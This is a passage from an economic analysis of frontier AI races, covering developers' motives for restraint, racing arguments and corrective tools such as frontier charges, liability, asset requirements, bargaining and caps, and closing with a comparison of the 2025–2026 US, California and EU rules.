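Developers' calls for regulation are also unclear evidence that they take society into account. Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". Firms may want common rules because they would reduce the pressure to cut corners. In his model, a firm also has a selfish reason to slow down first, since a convincing commitment to safety can lead its rivals to slow down too.

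Some critics see a simpler commercial motive for the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that they rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The newsletter's author concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. His stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original November date. He accepts that there was a delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

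Restraint is better evidence of concern when it clearly costs the company money and brings little in return. Tech Trenches quotes a possible example, Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. He also wants AI companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they follow the safety rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This would expose both Anthropic and its competitors to lawsuits, which a large firm may be better able to afford.

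The record of 2026 therefore doesn't support a precise value for w. Both companies slowed some work without an enforceable agreement, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. But the pauses lasted weeks, and both companies kept releasing new models. A developer that gave full weight to outsiders' losses would probably have done more, unless it thought the danger was small or expected its rivals to continue anyway.

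### What a socially minded firm would charge

Economists have a more exact description of concern for society when the choice is about prices. A firm that maximises profit sets its price P so that

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε,

where MC is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. This is Lerner's rule. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask how an AI firm should set its price if it also cares about society. The answer, which Lehr and Restrepo call the modified Lerner rule, is

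(P − MC)/P = ℳ/ε,

where ℳ summarises the firm's motives. It equals 1 for a firm that wants only profit.

Suppose an AI service costs $10 per unit to supply and ε is 2. The values of ℳ below are illustrative.

| What the firm cares about | ℳ | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1 | $20.00 |
| Profit, with a little weight on customers | 0.9 | $18.18 |
| Profit, with much more weight on customers | 0.5 | $13.33 |
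| Profit, with some weight on protecting jobs | 1.2 | $25.00 |

The second row follows a result in *What Do Shareholders Want?*, a paper on firms whose shareholders also care about customers. If shareholders value $10 of benefit to customers as much as $1 of profit, the firm should reduce its markup, as a share of the price, by about 10%.

Using US data, Lehr and Restrepo find that a firm that values general welfare should charge less than a profit-maximiser, because the gains from wider use outweigh its concerns about inequality. A firm focused on keeping the labour market stable should charge more in the short run, especially if its AI could replace low-paid workers. So two firms that care about outsiders might move their prices in opposite directions.

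This rule is about selling AI, not about when to stop developing it. A firm could offer its current model cheaply and still delay the next one. But the same disagreement appears when developers choose their speed, because some think they can protect the public by going faster.

### Racing for everyone's sake

Joe Benton, a former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote in a post quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) that safety researchers at AI companies see a dilemma. They think that "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they continue and may take part in enormous harm. Amodei gives a similar reason for not stopping when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

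Suppose a developer thinks that its own AI would cause a disaster with a probability of 5% if it won the race, and that a rival's would do so with a probability of 15%. The rival is racing. If the developer holds back, its chance of winning is 30%, and if it races, 50%. Each firm that races adds one percentage point to the risk, whoever wins, because there is less time for safety work. The expected loss, as a percentage of the loss from a disaster, is

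hold back: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15% + 1% = 13%

race: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% + 2% = 12%.

Racing is therefore safer by the developer's own estimate. In general, it reduces the expected loss if

(increase in the chance of winning) × (difference in danger) > extra danger from racing.

Here the left side is 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points, and the right side is 1.

The size of the disaster cancels out of this comparison, so caring more about outsiders will not change a developer's mind about racing. But it will lead the developer to accept a larger financial loss to win.

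But as with the two states in Tan's model, the rival may believe the same thing about itself. Suppose each firm thinks that its own AI has a 5% chance of causing disaster and the other's has a 15% chance. If both race, each expects a risk of 12%. If neither races, each has an even chance of winning and expects a risk of 10%. Both therefore consider the race more dangerous than mutual restraint, even though each joined it to reduce the danger.

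At least one of them must also be wrong about whose AI is safer. Such mistakes seem likely, since anyone who thought their own project would be unusually dangerous would have had a good reason not to start it.

Amodei's main claim is that a successful and responsible company makes its competitors safer. He rejects the idea that Anthropic is simply rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the example, if Anthropic's presence in the race cut the rival's 15% to 12%, the total risk when both firms race would fall from 12% to 10.5%, still slightly more than the 10% without a race.

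Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety practices it encourages still fall far short of what is needed. He adds that a company doesn't have to be in the lead to set a good example. Amodei partly accepts this last point, writing that the Race to the Top still works from behind, though less powerfully. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

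Whether a developer is right to race therefore depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. Developers have little reliable evidence about that. OpenAI said in its November statement that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

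## Taxes, liability, bargaining and limits on development

Welfare economics offers several ways to make a firm take account of the harm it does to others. A government can tax the harmful activity, a court can make the firm pay for the damage, the people affected can bargain with the firm, or a regulator can limit what it does. Economists developed these remedies mostly for cases like the paper mill, where one business harms another. An AI race is harder to correct because each firm ignores harm to its rivals as well as harm to outsiders. A remedy that addresses only one of these harms can leave the race going much too far.

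### A charge on advancing the frontier

Pigou proposed taxing each unit of an activity by the amount of harm that one more unit does to others. In an AI race, the activity is advancing the capability frontier. If a disaster would cause outsiders a one-off loss of L and the hazard rate is λ, each unit of advance causes them an expected loss of λL, so the tax is λL per unit.

In the running example, when outsiders would lose a flow of 2, or a one-off loss of 20, the social stopping point was 3.07. The hazard there is 0.171, so the charge is 0.171 × 20, or about 3.4. (This charge and the others on the running example are new calculations, not figures from a published model.)

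A charge of 3.4 wouldn't make either firm stop at 3.07. Each firm's flow profit there is about 2.15, which is worth 21.5 if it lasts forever. By Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rule, a firm that advances alone raises that value at a rate of 0.5 and risks losing it at a rate of 0.171. Its gain is therefore

21.5 × (0.5 − 0.171) ≈ 7.1 per unit of capability,

and only a charge of at least 7.1 would stop it.

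The difference comes from harm to the rival firm. About 5.4 of the 7.1 is profit that the firm takes from its rival by advancing. The other 1.7 is half of outsiders' expected loss, which is one firm's share when both advance together.

The table compares several charges. In each row, the charge rises in proportion to the hazard.

| What each firm pays | Charge at 3.07 | Where the race stops | Chance of disaster by then |
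|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.76 | 68% |
| Half of outsiders' expected loss | 1.7 | 5.15 | 57% |
| All of outsiders' expected loss | 3.4 | 4.51 | 47% |
| Enough to correct rival harm too | 7.1 | 3.07 | 26% |

The second row moves the stopping point only about a fifth of the distance needed, although it may look fairest because the two firms together pay for exactly the harm they are expected to do.

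The charge also has to keep rising. If one firm stopped at 3.07 and the charge stayed at 7.1, the other would gain more from each step as its lead grew, up to about 8.8 per unit. It would pay the charge and continue alone to about 5.06.

The government collects a charge before any disaster, so the charge works even for a disaster that would leave nobody to pay. But the government has to know the hazard to set it correctly. If its estimate of the hazard were half the true figure, the charges in the last row would be half as high, and the race would stop at 4.46 with a 46% chance of disaster.

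Developers may also disagree with the government about the danger. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe a related paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who find that an ordinary Pigouvian tax can't achieve the best outcome because regulators can't observe what developers believe. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose separate rules for experiments and public release.

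### Choosing the right thing to tax

A tax on AI companies' profits wouldn't slow the race in this model. A 50% profit tax halves both what a firm gains from another step and what it would lose in a disaster, so the firm still stops at 5.76.

A tax on sales could reduce welfare, even if it is set equal to the harm. In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), James Buchanan warned that this can happen when the firm has market power, because such a firm already sells too little.

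Suppose each unit of an AI service costs $20 to supply and does $10 of harm to other people. Customers will buy Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars. The best quantity for society is 70, where the price of $30 just covers both the cost and the harm. A monopolist would sell only 40 units, at $60 each. A tax of $10 per unit would cut that to 35, further from the best quantity.

An AI developer could easily charge too much for its current model and also build the next one too soon. A sales tax would make the first problem worse and do little about the second. Taxing the training of more capable models makes more sense.

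When outsiders have more to gain, the right charge can be negative, which means a subsidy. With the fast-growing surplus of 2e^(0.6t) used earlier, and nothing else at stake for outsiders, the social stopping point was 6.05, beyond where the race ends. Firms would need a subsidy of about 2.8 per unit to reach that point, and a tax would make the outcome worse in this case.

### Paying for harm after it happens

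Liability makes a firm compensate the people it harms. A firm that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has a reason to prevent that damage. Unlike a tax, liability doesn't require a regulator to estimate the hazard in advance. The developer uses its own knowledge of the risk, and the court only has to measure the damage that occurred.

This fails when the damage is larger than the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties who can't fully pay what a court has found they owe "judgment proof", and notes that they include firms as well as individuals.

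At $10 million per death, a pandemic that killed a million Americans would do $10 trillion of damage. A company worth $2 trillion could pay at most a fifth of that, so deaths beyond the first 200,000 would cost it nothing more.

Suppose the company's AI has a 1% chance of causing this pandemic, and a precaution costing $50 billion would remove the danger. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. This one would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, so it is cost-justified. But the company expects to pay only $20 billion in damages, so it saves money by doing nothing.

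Shavell (2005) finds that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often and take too little care. In a race, liability may therefore fail to make a developer with limited assets stop, or be careful while it continues.

In the running example, liability for the disaster would have no effect. A disaster already reduces the firm's future profits to zero, so the firm would have nothing left to pay with, and the race still ends at 5.76. After an extinction, there would also be no court and nobody to compensate.

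Even a firm with unlimited assets shouldn't always pay for all the harm. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer receives only part of the benefit from its AI, so full liability can make it too cautious. They find that a single developer has the right incentives when

(harm it doesn't pay for)/(harm it pays for) = (benefit to customers)/(profit).

For example, suppose a safe AI would bring its developer a profit of 10 and its customers a surplus of 30, while an unsafe one would do 400 of harm. In a one-off release decision, society should accept up to about a 9% chance that the AI is unsafe. A developer liable for all the harm would accept only 2.4%. With a liability of 100, the developer would make the best choice for society, because it would bear a quarter of the harm and receive a quarter of the benefit.

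Choi and colleagues add that competition requires a second correction. When two firms compete, the right liability makes their joint interests match society's, but each may still release its AI early to get ahead of the other. They also find that a firm may wait too long, hoping to learn from its rival's mistakes. Raising liability would make that delay worse.

### Making developers pay in advance

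One response to the judgment-proof problem is a minimum asset requirement, which requires a firm to have enough money before it starts (Shavell, 2005). A developer could deposit money that it would lose in a disaster and get back, with interest, when it stopped.

In the running example, each firm would have to post about 41.5 to make the race stop at 3.07. A firm that expected this outcome would be worth only about 15 at the start, so it would need to find almost three times its own value in cash. In practice, the requirement would ban all but the richest developers.

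Compulsory insurance would reduce the amount of cash needed. If an insurer charged each developer according to its risk, the premium would be much like Pigou's charge. The insurer could also inspect a developer's safety measures before covering it. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no reason to charge for damage beyond what they could pay. If they can't see how careful a developer is, insurance can make the developer less careful, since someone else will pay for its mistakes.

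Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a developer risked something much worse. The developer would survive these near misses, so it could pay.

Suppose a careless way of testing AI agents has a 1% chance each year of causing a break-in at another company and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. Courts could make the developer count that cost by adding $100 billion to the damages for each break-in, since 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion.

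This is a clever solution, but it depends on near misses having the same causes as catastrophes. If they don't, a developer could prevent the break-ins without reducing the larger danger. The developer would also have a strong incentive to hide any near miss. Another obstacle is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the break-in did $100 million of damage, the award in this example would be a thousand times the compensation.

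### Would double liability end the race?

Tan proposes a liability large enough to remove the suicide region, where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the earlier example, deployment cost 9, the AGI was 90% likely to be safe, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. Each state would deploy once a safe AGI was worth 10 to it, but the two states together would gain only if it was worth more than 32.

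Suppose that a state also has to pay a penalty of P if it deploys an unsafe AGI. It then deploys only when the prize is worth at least

(9 + 0.1P)/0.9.

A penalty of 200, twice each state's loss from a disaster, raises this threshold from 10 to 32. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

The rule delays deployment but doesn't end the race. If a safe AGI is worth 33, the state that deploys can expect to gain 29.7 from it. It also pays 9 to deploy and expects to lose 10 from a disaster and 20 from the penalty, for a net of −9.3. Letting the rival deploy is worse, at −10, so each state still hurries to be first, even though it expects a loss if it succeeds. But the two states together now gain from the deployment, because the penalty is only a transfer.

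A penalty of twice the loss is also correct only if nobody lives outside the two states. If the rest of the world would lose 800, the penalty would have to be 1,000, and the states would then wait until the prize was worth 121.

Tan wants states to post the money beforehand, and admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller penalty would still help a little; one of 50, for example, would raise the threshold from 10 to about 16. It is less clear who could make two rival states post anything, since no court has power over both.

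The written proposal also differs from the formula, because it makes a state lose its money for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows, while the formula makes it pay only if the AGI is unsafe. If that loss were certain, a penalty of 20 would have the same effect as a penalty of 200 that applied only 10% of the time. The smaller penalty makes the idea much more practical, but its success depends on whether certification can distinguish a safe AGI from an unsafe one.

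Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser of the race received about 34% of the value of a safe AGI, the threshold would again be 32. Counting the outside loss of 800 would raise the necessary share to about 46%. At 50%, neither state would want to deploy first, however safe the AGI was. Prize-sharing doesn't require impossible sums in advance, but the loser has to trust the winner to pay, which is hard if, as Tan assumes, the winner can dominate every rival.

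### Could outsiders pay developers to stop?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued that people could solve many of these problems by bargaining. If bargaining cost nothing, he reasoned, they would agree on the most valuable use of their resources whichever side the law favoured. A victim could pay a polluter to stop, or a polluter could pay a victim for permission to continue.

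In the running example, suppose both firms have reached a capability of 3.5. If both advanced by another unit, the firms would together gain about 2.3 and outsiders would lose about 4.1. If outsiders instead paid the firms 3 to stop, everyone would be better off.

The payment would have to go to both firms under one contract. If outsiders paid only one to stop, the other would continue to 5.76, and outsiders would gain nothing from the payment. Offering to pay developers for restraint could also encourage new companies to start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid.

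Coase stressed that bargaining usually has costs, and here they are enormous. Each of several billion people would benefit even if only the others paid, so each would have a reason to contribute nothing. Most of them don't know how dangerous an unreleased AI model is, and the developer that could tell them would be the one asking for money. Future generations can't take part.

If outsiders had a legal right to safety, developers would instead need permission from everyone at risk, and one person could block the project by refusing or demanding a fortune. Who holds the right would also change the result, as it did with the two versions of the Kaldor-Hicks test. In practice, a government would have to bargain on everyone's behalf, which is hard to distinguish from regulation.

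### Agreements among the developers

Developers are few enough to bargain with each other. But if they count only profits, the best they can do is the joint-profit stopping point of 4.02, which is still well above 3.07.

Companies that meet to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use those meetings to agree to raise prices. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan notes that US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to some joint research and standard-setting, which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. His model supports treating agreements on safety and pace differently from agreements on prices or output, though he adds that it doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

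Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about AI capabilities. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would take account of all the danger its research added. In his model, the laboratories would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even with no limit on their speed.

He points out that real laboratories would publish late, keep some work secret and inform foreign rivals. A more basic objection is that his model treats the catastrophe as a loss of human control. If the danger is instead that someone uses AI to make a weapon, publishing how to build more capable systems could greatly increase that danger.

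### A charge or a limit?

A government can also limit development directly. A common cap at 3.07 would correct for both rival harm and outsider harm, and the government wouldn't need to know how much of the problem came from each.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked whether a charge or a limit works better when the regulator doesn't know how much firms gain from an activity. Let b be how quickly the gain from one more unit falls as the activity increases, d how quickly the harm from one more unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the gain. In the simplest version of his model, the advantage of a charge over a limit is

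σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

A limit on an activity is better than a charge if, as the activity grows, the harm from each additional unit rises faster than the gain falls. Under a charge, firms decide how much of the activity to do, so a regulator who misjudges their gains gets more or less of it than intended. That error is serious if the harm rises steeply.

The running example seems to favour a limit. As capability rises from 3 to 4, a firm's gain from another unit of progress falls only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.9, while outsiders' expected loss rises from 3.3 to 5.0.

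But Weitzman compared a limit with a flat charge, and a charge that rises with the hazard can do better. If each firm's own progress turns out to raise its profit at a rate of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the social stopping point moves up to 3.78. The rising charge in the last row of the earlier table would let the firms go to 3.94, close to that point, while a cap would hold them at 3.07.

A cap works better than a charge if the developers are too optimistic. Suppose both firms believe the hazard is half its true level, while the government estimates it correctly. The same charge would then let them continue to 3.98, where the chance of disaster is 39%, while a cap would still stop them at 3.07. The choice therefore depends partly on whose judgement of the danger is more reliable. In a race, there is good reason not to rely on the developers' judgement, because the most optimistic developer is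 likely to go furthest.

A limit has to apply to something inspectors can measure. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, so the limit would have to tighten over time. Cheating would also be profitable, since with the cap at 3.07, a firm gains 7.1 per unit by breaking it. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than 14.2 per unit to deter cheating.

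Gan calculates that a shared rule delaying AI by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% in his main calibration.

### Learning before wider use

The models so far mostly treat the danger as known. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology whose dangers become clearer over time. As Choi and colleagues summarise it, society should adopt such a technology gradually at first and then faster.

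Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system has a 50% chance of causing visible harm in any given year. If a year passes without harm, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 11%. After three years without harm, it falls to about 3%.

Suppose using the system is worth 1 a year in each industry. If an accident in an industry would cost 5, the expected loss in the first year is 0.5, so that industry should start at once. If an accident would cost 15, the expected loss is 1.5 at first and 0.8 after a year without harm, so the industry should wait a year. If an accident would cost 50, it should wait three years.

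Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a technology's damage grows in proportion to its productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The same tax on every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because some industries need to wait longer than others to adopt the technology.

This is good advice for deciding where to use an existing AI system, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to build a more powerful one. Safe use of the current model is weak evidence of whether the next one will cross a dangerous threshold, and nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gans that makes the similar point that the value of waiting depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can reverse it.

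### Correcting only part of the problem

Governments can rarely fix everything at once. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one condition for an efficient economy can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse.

In an AI race, charging firms for outsiders' losses while ignoring outsiders' gains can be worse than not charging them. Suppose outsiders have a constant stake of 20 and a surplus of 2e^(0.6t). Without a charge, the race stops at 5.76, slightly beyond the best point of 5.19, and is worth 285 in total. Now suppose a government makes each firm pay for the risk to the constant stake but ignores the surplus. The charge on the first step would be 10 per unit, more than twice what the firm would gain from that step, so the firms would never begin and the total would be 240.

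A government may also have power over only one of the developers. In the original example, if one firm paid the highest charge in the table and its foreign rival paid nothing, the rival would still go to 5.76, and the country that imposed the charge would have a weaker firm. The government might do better to charge any developer that sells AI to its citizens, wherever that developer is based.

### What the current rules reach

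On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

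The companies have since accepted some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

The accord covers safety effort, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI or make them pay for harm. Gan uses his model to estimate the effect of this kind of agreement. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the laboratories would also respond to the lower danger by speeding up, raising the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a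 common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

Laws in California and the European Union are binding, but they also mostly address safety effort. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic was reported to be seeking a valuation two million times that amount.

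The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide sales, and regulators can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. This power to restrict or withdraw models is the closest any of these rules comes to a limit on development, but it applies to selling a model in Europe, not to training one.

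Victims seeking compensation mostly have to rely on general law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and was due to apply from December 2026. It covers injuries and some damage to people's property and data. In the United States, a company harmed by a careless developer can sue under ordinary negligence law.

| Rule | Limits speed? | Requires safety effort? | Makes developers compensate victims? |
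|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Yes, but voluntary | No |
| California's 2025 act | No | Yes, mainly by requiring disclosure | No |
| EU AI Act | Only by restricting sales | Yes | No |
| EU product liability | No | Indirectly | Yes, for some losses |
| US negligence law | No | Indirectly | Yes, up to what the developer can pay |

The US position on liability may become clearer soon. Baker Botts reports that a federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, is also investigating several of the companies. Stronger liability would help the victims of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, since the developers can afford to pay for the damage. It would do much less about a disaster that bankrupted the developers or killed everyone. To address that risk,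 a government would need a charge or a limit that applied before the danger arrived.
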